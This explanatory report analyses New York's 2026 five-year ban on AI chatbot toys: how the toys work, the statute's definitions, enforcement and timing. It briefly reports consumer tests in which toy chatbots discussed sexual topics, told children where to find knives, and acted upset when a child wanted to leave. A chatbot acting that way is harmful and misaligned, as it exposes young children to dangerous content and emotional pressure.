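# New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys

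## What AI chatbot toys are and what New York has banned

On November 24, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans AI chatbot toys in New York for five years. A chatbot toy is a stuffed animal, doll or small robot that holds a spoken conversation with a child, using the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The law forbids making, distributing or selling these toys for children aged 12 or younger. Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that it applies to online sellers as well as physical shops. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The ban takes effect on February 22, 2027, after the 2026 holiday season.

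### How a chatbot toy works

The toy itself contains a microphone, a speaker, a battery and a wi-fi chip, and sometimes a camera or a screen. Most of the processing happens on remote servers. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and technology, reviewed three popular toys, all of which connect to the internet to hold a conversation.

When a child asks a toy panda why the moon is out in the daytime, a microphone picks up the question. Some toys record only after a button press or a trigger word, while others listen all the time. Speech-recognition software, usually on a server, then turns the recording into text. Small children's speech is hard to transcribe because they mumble, trail off and make up words, and any mistake in the text carries through to the answer. Common Sense Media's testers found that some toys missed what a person had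 said and some activated at the wrong moment.

The text goes to a language model, the AI system that generates a chatbot's replies from the conversation so far. A language model is trained on an enormous quantity of writing to continue a passage plausibly, one word or piece of a word at a time. The toy company gives it the panda's character by placing written instructions before the child's words. These specify a name, a cheerful manner, short sentences and subjects to avoid. At every turn, the company's software sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and the new question, and the model generates the panda's next line.

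"Safety filter" is a loose term for any instruction, training or software check meant to stop a chatbot from giving unsuitable replies. The list of forbidden subjects is one example. The model's maker will also have trained it to decline certain requests, and a separate program may scan the child's question or the finished reply and block it. All of these can fail, because instructions and training only make a bad answer less likely, and a scanner blocks only what it detects. Common Sense Media partly blames the fact that models learn from material written for adults and developers add protections for children afterward. Tests of toys on sale in 2026 showed that the filters are especially prone to fail in long conversations. One plausible reason is that the opening instructions become a smaller share of the text the model is working from.

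Once a reply clears the filters, speech-synthesis software reads it out in the character's voice and the toy plays the sound. Some newer AI models take in and produce audio directly, which merges several of these steps. Several Amazon listings also advertised the ability to clone family members' voices, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026), written for the child advocacy group Fairplay.

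A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A toy panda can ask on Tuesday how Monday's trip to the dentist went because the company's software stored a transcript or notes and added them to Tuesday's instructions. Most chatbot toys keep this material in the cloud, on servers the company owns or rents. Memory matters a good deal under the New York law because the law depends on whether a toy contains an "AI companion", roughly a system designed to simulate a continuing relationship with its user.

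Parents usually manage these toys through a phone app, which may offer content settings, time limits, a usage log or a history of the child's conversations with the toy. Of the toys Common Sense Media reviewed, Grem and Bondu gave written transcripts, but Miko 3 did not. Many toys also come with a subscription or a usage cap, and some limit free conversation to 30 hours a month. Each reply uses a little computing power that the company must pay for, which gives it a reason to charge for or limit use.

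A doll that plays recorded phrases has none of this technology. Someone wrote each phrase and an actor recorded it, so the manufacturer could listen to them all before the doll left the factory. Later "smart" toys could respond to a child's speech, but they still drew their answers from prewritten lines. A chatbot toy has no script to check. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund has observed that such toys "won't typically respond the same way twice" (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The variety is a selling point because a child takes longer to tire of the toy, but it also means that even the manufacturer doesn't know in advance everything the toy might say.

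A company can also change a chatbot toy after purchase, rewriting its instructions or switching it to another language model overnight without physical access to the toy. A safety test therefore samples only the answers the toy gave on certain days, with the software running at the time. A bad answer proves that the toy could produce it, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a doll with twenty recorded phrases.

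### Who supplies the AI

Training a capable language model costs far more than a typical toy company could spend, so most toy companies rent one. OpenAI, Google and other AI developers sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get a reply. The toy company contributes the character, the instructions, the app and the plush. Another business often sells the toy. Most of the toys that Fairplay's coalition found on Amazon came from little-known third-party vendors.

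The companies that make the models mostly do not offer their own chatbots to young children. OpenAI, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 and Anthropic sets it at 18, according to Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, which covers a PIRG investigation from March 2026. Those limits apply to people using the companies' own products. When a child talks to a toy that uses an OpenAI model, the toy company holds the OpenAI account, and a separate set of rules governs what it may build.

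Those rules differ. OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and has described keeping minors safe as the toymakers' responsibility. Google forbids developers to put its AI into products for minors at all, which looks like the stricter policy until one goes shopping: PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, Google's family of models. (Sellers' claims of this sort are hard to check, and some may be false.)

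PIRG also tried signing up as a developer with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated chatbot teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI told PIRG that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs automated checks for harmful use. That may well be true, but this enforcement happens after a developer has started, and PIRG mainly objected to the lack of questions beforehand.

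The case of FoloToy shows that it can be hard to tell which AI model a toy uses. In November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG's yearly toy safety report, warned about disturbing conversations with AI toys. One of the worst offenders was a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI announced that it had cut off the company's access. Months later, FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the block remained in place. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Anyone can download and run those models independently, so OpenAI would have had no access to withdraw. OpenAI did not clarify what had happened, and neither PIRG nor a parent reading the product page could tell which model was answering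 the child.

The mismatch was still easy to find a year later. One of the Amazon listings that Fairplay's coalition examined in November 2026 was for a plush bunny for ages 3 and up that connected to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

### The market in late 2026

Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 are fairly typical of the better-known products. Grem is a soft toy from the company Curio, Bondu is a plush dinosaur, and Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot with a screen for a face. Their makers present them as companions that also help a child learn, which parents say they want. In a national poll by Common Sense Media, 70% of parents called helping their child learn extremely or very important in an AI toy. There are also many cheaper, more obscure brands. PIRG's 2026 tests included the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, a stuffed animal that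 cost $120, as reported in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

The total number of such toys is hard to determine. While preparing a letter to Amazon and eBay, Fairplay's coalition found more than 50 on Amazon's US site and nearly 30 on its UK site. These counts cover only toys on sale, so they don't measure how many toys children have at home. Fairplay calls AI toys cheap and easy to buy, although the GoLabs panda, at $120, is fairly expensive for a stuffed animal.

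The advertised ages are often inconsistent. Many of the Amazon listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but 16 to 18 in the age field on the same page. Common Sense Media found that some toys labeled 13+ are cuddly and brightly colored, and are advertised with children aged 3 to 8. Sellers might choose a high age label for several reasons, including the AI supplier's terms. The label is a poor guide to who will play with the toy, which complicates a law that applies only to toys for children 12 or younger.

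In 2025 Mattel, the maker of Barbie and Hot Wheels, announced a partnership with OpenAI. A Mattel chatbot toy would bring a household name into a market of startups and anonymous vendors. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* raised the prospect of a wave of AI toys from Mattel and its competitors. By March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand had asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing age-inappropriate toys unfairly and deceptively, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026).

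In the weeks around Hochul's signature, the biggest sellers began removing AI toys on their own. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down the toys that PIRG had flagged, Belsky (2026) reported on November 21 in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. By December 3 Amazon had gone much further. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) listed eight brands among the removals, including Miko, Curio, Alilo and GoLabs, but not Mattel. The next day Fairplay announced that eBay was also removing AI toys for children (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*).

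It is hard to say how long the toys will stay off Amazon. The company told PIRG that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements, but Fairplay's Rachel Franz said it was unclear how that approval would work. Franz also said Amazon had missed a few toys. A manufacturer that loses its Amazon listing can still sell from its own website, at least until New York's ban starts in February. AI companions marketed to adults remained on sale at Amazon throughout.

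## Which toys the ban covers

Section 1800, which the new law adds to New York's General Business Law, defines a chatbot toy as an "AI companion" that is "embedded in or integrated with a children's toy." The legislature took the term "AI companion" from a 2025 New York law on chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and "children's toy" from a federal law on chemicals in plastic. A product has to meet both definitions, and the definition of an AI companion is much narrower than the everyday idea of a toy with a chatbot in it.

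The text published by the New York State Assembly has no exemptions beyond those in the terms it borrows. It also sets no conditions on internet access, price or the content of the toy's replies. FoloToy's Kumma bear cut off inappropriate conversations in PIRG's 2026 tests, according to Daily Voice, but that would not exempt it. A toy also would not fall under the ban just because it told a child where to find knives.

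### What counts as an AI companion

The 2025 law responded to people, especially teenagers, using online chatbots for emotional support, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Its definition is in section 1700(4), which appears in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025). An AI companion is a system that uses artificial intelligence and is "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

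- retaining information about earlier interactions or sessions, and about the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged;
- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
- sustaining a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The relationship can be platonic, so a toy that plays the part of a best friend qualifies as readily as a virtual girlfriend.

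On the ordinary reading, a toy has to do all of these things, because "and" joins the items and nothing in the wording presents them as examples. Lawmakers knew how to write an open list, or one in which any single item is enough. The law's next paragraph gives kinds of human relationship that "include, but shall not be limited to" certain types. A separate law on chatbots used by minors, which Hochul signed in October 2026, defines unsafe features as "one or more" of the twelve it lists.

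The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version of that October law, gives the same reading. The Council, a New York business association, described the 2025 definition as limited to systems that simulate a relationship through stored data, unsolicited emotional questions and ongoing personal dialogue. It had a motive to make the existing definition look narrow, since it was attacking the new one as too broad, but the grammar of the existing definition supports its reading.

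A toy can easily fall outside the definition of an AI companion. If its makers designed it never to ask an unprompted question about feelings, it does not qualify, even if it remembers a child perfectly and chats about school for hours.

The attorney general would still have some room to argue, because several of the terms, including "designed to," are loose. A language model may generate a question like "Did that make you sad?" without being instructed to, so a toymaker could say it never designed this behavior. But a company that picks a talkative model, gives it the character of a loving friend and sells the result has arguably designed that behavior. The toy's written instructions would be good evidence either way, as would advertising that promises a friend.

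The ban doesn't define "emotion-based" either. The October law contains almost the same phrase, and the Business Council complained that the wording would cover a chatbot asking "How can I help you today?" That reading seems too broad. The Council's other example, "How are you feeling?", clearly fits, and "How was school?" is a borderline case.

The definition is loosest on memory, where it covers information on "prior interactions or user sessions." If an interaction can be one exchange within a conversation, nearly every toy that runs on a language model retains prior interactions, because the model receives the conversation so far at every turn. If an interaction means roughly the same as a session, the definition covers only toys that carry information over from one conversation to the next. The narrower reading looks more natural because the definition requires a "sustained" relationship,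 but the "or" between "interactions" and "user sessions" gives the wider reading some support.

Section 1700(4) also excludes systems that a business uses only for customer service or internal purposes, and those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. Most of these exclusions are irrelevant to toys. A company might try to present a talking robot as a research assistant for homework, but it would have to show that this was the main purpose of both the design and the marketing. That would be hard if the robot has a name and a smiling face and asks about the child's day. There is no exclusion for education as such, although many makers sell these toys as a way to learn.

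The October law did not change this. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, by LaCasse, reported that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to a much broader class, "covered AI companions," meaning any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Most chatbot toys would presumably qualify. But the October text, available from the New York State Assembly, provides that it does not "supersede, amend, or repeal" article 47, which contains section 1700. The toy law refers to section 1700 and does not use the broader term.

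(Anyone looking this up should watch the numbering. Both laws add an "article 48" with a "section 1800," and each defines "AI companion" there. The October version leaves out the exclusions and the toy version keeps them.)

The broader term also makes it harder to argue that a court should interpret the narrow one broadly. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the toy bill in the Senate, was also among the senators who introduced the October bill. Lawmakers had a wider definition available in the same session, but they kept the toy bill's definition of a chatbot toy word for word from the March draft published by the New York State Assembly to the version Hochul signed.

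### What counts as a children's toy

The federal half of the test comes from a 2008 law that limits phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. *Prohibition on sale of certain products containing specified phthalates* (15 U.S.C. § 2057c) defines a children's toy as a consumer product that the manufacturer designed or intended for a child of 12 or younger to use in play. New York adopted this definition along with "any successor provision," so the scope of its ban would change if Congress replaced the definition with one that had a different age limit.

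The federal statute lists four factors for judging a manufacturer's intention. The first is the manufacturer's own statement about the product's use, including a label, but only "if such statement is reasonable." The second is whether the packaging, display, promotion or advertising presents the product as suitable for that age. The third is whether consumers commonly recognize it as meant for that age. The fourth is the age guidelines of the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The statute names guidelines from 2002 and any successors, and the CPSC now uses a set from January 2020.

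The CPSC explains how it weighs these factors in its guidance *Children's Products*. The guidance covers a related term, "children's product," and a New York court would not have to follow it. But the factors are practically the same, so it is an obvious place for a court or a toymaker to look. The CPSC says a company cannot avoid this classification just by labeling its product for older users, because the label has to be reasonably consistent with how people can be expected to use the product. Animal motifs, bright primary colors, oversized buttons and features that invite imaginative play make a product more likely to count as a children's product. The agency also gives more weight to large, high-contrast letters on the front of a package than to small print on the side.

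Under federal law, a children's product must be "primarily" for children 12 or younger, according to govinfo's *Definitions*, and the CPSC relies on that word to separate children's products from those for all ages. The federal definition of a children's toy doesn't include "primarily", so a company that sells a talking robot "for the whole family" may find it harder to escape New York's ban than the CPSC's guidance would suggest. If the company intended a 10-year-old to play with the robot, the ban might apply even if a grandparent was just as likely to play with it. It is uncertain whether a court would go that far.

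The ban does not cover a toy that its maker actually intends only for teenagers. California's ban has a higher age limit, covering toys for children under 16.

### Five products under both tests

The ban is not yet in force, so no court has applied the definition to an actual toy. The likely results given here are based only on the definition's wording.

| Product | AI companion? | Children's toy? | Does the ban cover it? |
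|---|---|---|---|
| Plush bear that remembers the child and asks about feelings | Yes | Yes | Clearly yes |
| Robot that answers questions but stores nothing | No | Yes | No, but arguable if it also holds personal conversations |
| Doll with recorded phrases | No | Yes | Clearly no |
| Smart speaker or tablet app | Possibly | Usually not | No, but arguable for a speaker made for children |
| Plush toy labeled 16+ but advertised for age 3 | Depends on its software | Almost certainly | Yes, if the software meets the companion test |

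Suppose a plush bear greets a four-year-old by name on Tuesday, brings up Monday's trip to the dentist and asks whether it was scary. The bear has used its memory, asked an unprompted question about an emotion and continued a conversation about the child's life. If its maker designed it to behave this way, the ban almost certainly covers it.

Real toys are harder to classify from published tests, because testers mostly weren't checking for these features. Hughes reported that PIRG found some toys acted upset when a child had to leave. That is good evidence of a design that simulates a relationship, but acting upset isn't the same as asking an emotional question, so the attorney general would still have to show that the toys ask such questions and have the required memory. Alilo's chatbot bunny is clearly a children's toy, since the company markets it for children as young as 3, but its sexually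 explicit answers don't help to show that it is an AI companion.

The ban does not cover a robot that explains why the sky is blue and then deletes the exchange, even if it runs on the same language model as the bear, because it has no memory, asks nothing about feelings and doesn't discuss the child's life. If the robot instead asks how the child is feeling, talks about it for half an hour and deletes the conversation when the child switches it off, whether the ban applies depends on what "prior interactions" means, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

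*New York's chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, correctly says that recorded phrases or a button do not by themselves make a toy a chatbot toy. A doll with only those features contains no artificial intelligence.

The ban may also cover some older "smart" toys, but this is less clear. A doll might use speech recognition to understand a child, store the name of the family dog, and pick its replies from a script that includes "You sound sad. What happened?" It might count as an AI companion, although few people would call it a chatbot, because the definition covers systems that use any artificial intelligence, not only generative AI, and the doll's speech recognition is AI. The maker's best argument would be that a fixed script can't sustain a dialogue about a child's personal life.

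**The smart speaker or tablet app.** An ordinary smart speaker is a household device that children also use. The CPSC does not generally treat media players and electronic devices as children's products unless they have childish decoration, are sized for children or have marketing that appeals mainly to them. A speaker shaped like a panda and sold for bedtime stories might therefore count as a children's product.

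The ban doesn't cover an AI companion app on a family tablet, because the tablet isn't a toy. A child could use the tablet to talk to the same AI character that New York forbids companies to put inside a plush panda, although the October law's rules for minors would apply to the app.

**The plush toy labeled 16+** matches real Amazon listings that Verghese described, which gave contradictory ages. The label counts only if it is reasonable, and 16+ hardly seems reasonable for a cuddly animal that the same page advertises for three-year-olds. The CPSC's view about large letters and small print also supports giving more weight to the "3+" in a listing's title than to an age setting further down the page.

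The federal definition depends on what the manufacturer intended, but the seller is often a different business. A manufacturer might object that a reseller advertised its adult desk companion to toddlers without permission. The advertising factor doesn't specify who placed the advertisement, so the listing would still be evidence, though weaker evidence of the manufacturer's intention.

A high price can help a product that is consistently marketed to adults fall outside the ban, because the CPSC treats a very high price as a possible sign that people won't give the product to a child. The AI toys on Amazon's US site cost between $29 and $499, so price might help the most expensive ones. Other features could count against the maker. For example, Ropet's robotic pet has a "Minor Mode," which suggests that the company expects some users to be minors, though a minor could be 15.

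### How press summaries differ from the text

Many descriptions of the ban make it sound broader than it is. The Pluribus News headline, *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*, doesn't specify the kind of AI. Hughes described a ban on toys "integrated with artificial intelligence" and marketed to children 12 and under. Gounardes's own press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2026), referred to "AI-powered toys." FingerLakes1.com's advice to holiday shoppers did mention the AI companion, but reduced the test to whether the companion can interact with the child, which nearly any chatbot could do.

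*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), also from FingerLakes1.com, described the toys too narrowly as "internet-connected." The statute does not require an internet connection, so a toy that ran a small open-weight model offline on its own chip would be a chatbot toy if it met both tests.

The broad summaries do match what Senator Gounardes set out to do. City & State (2026) reported that in March he told an audience there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear or Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it. On the ordinary reading, however, the signed text allows a chatbot in a Barbie if the chatbot keeps no memory of the child or never asks about feelings unprompted.

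Fairplay's count of AI toys on Amazon used the everyday meaning of "AI toy", so it is not a count of toys that New York has banned. Similarly, a shop in Buffalo that still has a talking robot on its shelves next March isn't necessarily breaking the law. That depends on what the robot remembers and what its makers designed it to ask.

### Redesigning a toy to escape the ban

The cheapest way for a company to avoid the ban is to change the toy's software. If the definition requires memory, emotional questions and personal dialogue together, the company only has to remove one of them. Long-term memory is the easiest to remove reliably, because the company can stop storing transcripts and notes. But a toy that doesn't remember its owner from one day to the next would be harder to sell as a companion.

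A company could instead instruct the toy not to ask about feelings, though the toy might still ask occasionally. Occasional questions probably wouldn't show that the company had designed the toy to ask them, but frequent ones that the company knew about and did nothing to stop might.

The October law pushes toymakers in the same direction, since the features it keeps from minors include unprompted emotional questions and the use of personal matters from earlier sessions. A company that removed both in January to comply would, on the ordinary reading, no longer be selling an AI companion when the toy ban begins on February 22. Oddly, the ban would then mostly catch toys whose makers were already breaking the October law, while a toy that complied could stay on sale with a chatbot inside.

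Moving the AI out of the toy looks like a less promising way to avoid the ban, because the definition covers a companion "integrated with" a toy as well as one embedded in it. A company could sell a plush bear containing only a Bluetooth speaker and put the character in a phone app, but a bear that does nothing without its app is a fairly clear case of integration. The ban would be harder to apply to a general-purpose app that can speak through any speaker, including one in a bear.

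A manufacturer can't avoid the ban just by changing the age on the box, but it might by changing the whole product. The CPSC acknowledges that manufacturers have a lot of control over how it classifies a product, through design, packaging and marketing. A company that drops the animal shape, sells through electronics shops and advertises to adults can credibly argue that it no longer makes a children's toy. It has also stopped selling to small children, which is presumably what the legislature wanted.

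A company might try to avoid the ban by selling a talking bunny as a sleep aid. The same federal section has a separate term, "child care article," for products that help children aged 3 and younger sleep or feed, and New York did not adopt that term. This is probably a weak defense, because the manufacturer knows that toddlers also play with plush bunnies.

Remote updates are a bigger problem because a toy could be sold with no memory and gain one a week later, when the company changes its software. Section 1800 doesn't specify when the AI companion has to be present. Fairplay's Rachel Franz has urged Amazon to make sure manufacturers aren't "finding loopholes" when they list AI products, according to Giella, but checking a listing would not reveal a feature the company switched on after the sale.

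## Who is bound, what the penalties are and when the ban applies

Section 1801 forbids any person or business to "manufacture, exchange, hold for sale, distribute, or sell" a chatbot toy in New York. It also binds their agents, employees, affiliates and owners, and it has no exception for small shops, charities or secondhand sellers. The penalty clause is narrower and may not cover ordinary shops.

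### The five forbidden acts

A Buffalo toy shop that sells a chatbot toy in March 2027 breaks section 1801. So does a shop that holds one for sale, even if nobody buys it, and a wholesaler that delivers one to either shop after the ban begins. The meaning of "exchange" is less obvious. Lawmakers presumably wanted to stop businesses from using barter to avoid a ban on sales, but the word also seems to cover a shop that swaps a customer's broken chatbot bear for a new one under warranty.

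The words "in this state" come at the end of the list and most naturally apply to all five acts. A company therefore can't hold chatbot toys for sale in a Syracuse warehouse, even if all of them are going to Ohio. It can hold them in a New Jersey warehouse, but once it ships one to Brooklyn, the attorney general can argue that it sold and distributed the toy in New York, where the customer ordered and received it. The company might reply that it completed the sale in New Jersey, when it handed the parcel to a courier.

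New York's October law on chatbots used by minors is clearer about its reach beyond the state. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, it applies to conduct "in whole or in part" in the state and lets the attorney general sue people "within or outside the state." The toy law has neither phrase. Constitutional objections aside, a court would probably still apply the ban to online orders placed from New York, since otherwise any seller could escape it by moving out of state. Even then, the state could have trouble collecting a penalty from an anonymous overseas vendor.

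It is less clear whether the ban covers online marketplaces. When an independent vendor lists a toy on Amazon, the vendor is the seller, and Amazon could argue that it is not. But if Amazon also stores the toy in a New York warehouse and delivers it, the terms "hold for sale" and "distribute" seem to apply, whoever owns the toy. A platform that only hosts the listing has a better defense, although the attorney general might call it the vendor's agent. The question may not come up soon because, according to Verghese, Amazon's removals cover the US and Canada and eBay's are worldwide.

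Section 1801 does not prohibit buying, owning or using a chatbot toy, so families can keep the ones they have. A New Yorker can also buy one in Pennsylvania and bring it home. Giving it to a grandchild should also be legal, because a single present isn't what people usually mean by distribution. A charity that hands out a hundred donated chatbot toys at a toy drive is more likely to violate the ban, since a business or person can distribute a toy without charging for it.

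The ban also covers resale. A parent who sells a used chatbot toy at a yard sale in 2028 breaks section 1801 as written, because "no person" may sell one and nothing in the law limits it to new toys or to people in the toy business. The parent would face almost no practical risk, since the attorney general seems very unlikely to pursue a yard sale and the enforcement clause probably wouldn't allow it.

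### What the attorney general can do

The office of Attorney General Letitia James will enforce the ban. The toy law does not also let city consumer offices enforce it, as some New York laws do. One example is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 743*, which lets these offices enforce an article alongside the attorney general.

Under section 1802, the attorney general can sue if they believe, "from evidence satisfactory to them," that an operator has committed one of the forbidden acts or is about to. The threshold is low because it depends on the attorney general's own view of the evidence, but a judge still decides whether the defendant broke the law. Since the section covers acts an operator is about to commit, the state can sue before the first sale, for instance if a toymaker advertises a New York launch. The attorney general may also decide not to sue.

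The plaintiff can ask for an injunction, which is a court order to stop, and for civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Section 1802 creates no crime, so a defendant pays these penalties to the state without a criminal conviction.

Because a lawsuit can take years, the section also allows temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions under article 63 of the state's civil practice rules. In the first weeks of a case, a judge could order a toymaker to stop selling a product before ruling on whether it is a chatbot toy. For a company that makes much of its money in November and December, an early order might hurt more than the eventual penalty.

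The attorney general doesn't have to prove that a toy injured anyone, only that it meets the definition of a chatbot toy and that the defendant did one of the five forbidden things with it. A judge might consider whether the toy upset or endangered a child when setting the penalty, but not when deciding whether the ban was violated. Other New York consumer laws, including Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 778-DDD*, also don't require proof of injury, but the provision is particularly useful here because evidence on how these toys affect children is still limited.

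New York's ban gives families no express right to sue, whereas California's allows private lawsuits. A New York parent can complain to the attorney general, or bring an ordinary claim if a toy causes an injury, but section 1802 does not provide damages just because a shop sold a banned toy.

The toy law doesn't mention refunds or recalls. It also leaves out two provisions in New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), the matching section of the state's 2025 law on AI companions. That section lets the attorney general seek "such other remedies as the court may deem appropriate" and sends the penalties to a suicide prevention fund.

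### Is a shop an "operator"?

Section 1801 binds everyone, but section 1802 lets the attorney general sue only an operator, meaning a person or business that "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy." A toymaker that sells a talking plush and runs the software behind it qualifies, but a shop that only resells toys from a wholesaler may not.

An amendment created the gap between whom the ban binds and whom the attorney general can sue. The New York State Senate's March draft let the attorney general sue "any person, firm, corporation" or other entity bound by the prohibition. The amended bill replaced that list with "operator" in the enforcement provision but didn't change whom the prohibition binds.

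Much of the new wording matches the enforcement section of the 2025 law, where "operator" fits because that law puts duties only on operators. My best guess is that the drafters copied the word by mistake. But lawmakers may have meant to spare retailers, and courts tend to assume that a legislature changes words for a reason.

The attorney general's best argument rests on the word "provides." If it meant the same as "operates," lawmakers wouldn't have needed it, and in everyday English a shop that sells a bear with an AI companion inside has provided the companion. This reading also makes sense of the ban on holding toys for sale, which otherwise mostly couldn't be enforced against the businesses that do it most.

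A shop would argue that selling the toy does not make it an operator. In the version of the law published by the New York State Senate, a "user" is a consumer who is neither an operator nor a "seller, reseller, distributor, or commercial provider" of the toy. Most of that list would be unnecessary if every seller were an operator. The shop could add that it provides only the toy, while the toymaker provides the companion from its own servers, through an app that the parent signs up for.

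The shop probably has the stronger argument, mainly because of the amendment, but the question is close enough that few retailers would want to be the test case. A retailer that sells a store-brand robot and runs the robot's app would not have that defense.

For section 1802 to apply, an operator must also have committed one of the five forbidden acts. OpenAI, for example, might rent a language model to a toymaker. Even if a court decided that this amounts to providing an AI companion, OpenAI would not have made or sold a toy. If a Texas toymaker sells its bears to an independent reseller, who then sells them in Albany, the reseller has sold chatbot toys in New York but may not be an operator. The toymaker is an operator but can argue that it sold nothing in New York. The attorney general would have to argue that the toymaker distributed the bears there through the reseller, which is easier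 if the toymaker knew where they were going.

### Other powers the state could use

Executive Law 63(12), the statute behind James's civil fraud case against Donald Trump, could fill part of the gap. It applies when "any person" engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business, according to an opinion published by the New York Courts. Selling a chatbot toy is illegal under section 1801 whether or not the seller is an operator, so the statute would seem to cover a shop that kept selling them, though probably not one that made a single sale.

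In a case against the publisher Ralph Ginzburg, Judge Greenfield listed the remedies under this statute as an injunction, restitution, damages and the cancellation of a business certificate. The attorney general could therefore use it to stop a shop's sales and get customers their money back, which section 1802 doesn't expressly offer even against operators. But the list has no daily penalty, so a shop that fell outside section 1802 would risk a court order and refunds but not $15,000 a day.

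Section 63(12) covers illegal acts in general and doesn't require the broken law to refer to it, so two objections retailers might raise look weak. The first is that the toy law never mentions 63(12), although lawmakers know how to invoke it: another law published by the New York State Senate expressly treats repeated violations as "persistent fraud or illegality" under that statute. The second is that lawmakers chose the word "operator" because they meant to leave shops alone.

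The state's consumer protection law fits less well. Sections 349 and 350 of the General Business Law forbid deceptive practices and false advertising, but a shop that sells a banned toy hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, although advertising the toy as legal in New York might be deceptive. The attorney general must usually send notice by certified mail before suing under these sections, according to an opinion on FindLaw.

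### How the penalties add up

The maximum penalty for one violation is $15,000 a day, the price of 125 GoLabs pandas at $120 each. A violation that lasts 30 days can bring a penalty of up to $450,000, and two violations over the same 30 days can bring up to $900,000. A judge can set any lower amount, and the law has no formula or list of factors for choosing one.

Hughes gave the penalty as up to $15,000 a day, omitting the words "for each violation." Those words matter because the law doesn't specify whether a violation is a model of toy, a listing or an individual toy. Suppose a toymaker holds 100 identical bears for sale in New York for 30 days and advertises them in two online listings.

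| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 | $450,000 |
| Each listing | 2 | $900,000 |
| Each toy held for sale | 100 | $45 million |

If the state counted only completed sales, the maximum penalty for 100 sales would be $1.5 million. Each sale happens on one day, so the total wouldn't depend on how long the toymaker took to sell the toys.

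New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*, which covers social media companies, uses the same figure of $15,000 per violation per day but lists the failures that count as violations, such as not posting terms of service. The toy law allows state agencies to make rules needed to put it into effect, and a rule might settle how to count violations. Without one, the first judge to impose a penalty will have to decide. Counting violations per toy produces such large sums that a judge would probably hesitate to impose them in full, but this reading gives the attorney general a lot of leverage in settlement talks.

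### When the ban starts and ends

Hochul signed the law on November 24, 2026, and it takes effect on the 90th day after that, February 22, 2027. The March draft set a 60-day wait, which would have meant January 23. The ban would have missed the 2026 holiday season either way because Hochul signed it so late in the year.

The ban expires on February 22, 2032, five years after it starts. Hughes described it as lasting "through 2031," which is about seven weeks too short. The ban covers five holiday seasons, from 2027 to 2031.

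The ban expires automatically, so the legislature doesn't have to vote to end it and nobody has to show that the toys have become safe. Lawmakers would have to pass a new law to extend the ban, replace it with safety rules or repeal it early.

### Unsold stock

The law has no sell-through clause, which would let shops clear goods they bought before the ban. A shop that ordered talking bears in October 2026 and still has ten in its stockroom on February 22 is holding them for sale, regardless of when it ordered them. The 90-day wait is in effect the sell-through period, and it could encourage shops to discount their remaining chatbot toys in January and February.

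After that, a shop can take the toys off sale and store them, since section 1801 forbids holding them only if they are held "for sale." Returning them to an out-of-state supplier is probably allowed too, although a very literal reader might call it distribution. A manufacturer could also permanently remove the AI companion, which would leave an ordinary plush toy that anyone may sell.

Customers will return some holiday presents after the ban begins. A shop can give a refund for a chatbot toy, but it can't resell the toy or exchange it for another of the same model.

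### Toys already in homes

A chatbot toy bought in December 2026 can keep operating after February 22, because the five forbidden acts don't include running its servers or charging a monthly subscription. It is less clear whether the ban covers a software update that adds an AI companion to a toy that didn't have one. The attorney general could argue that the company manufactured a chatbot toy remotely, but it would be hard to show that it did so in New York if its engineers and servers were elsewhere.

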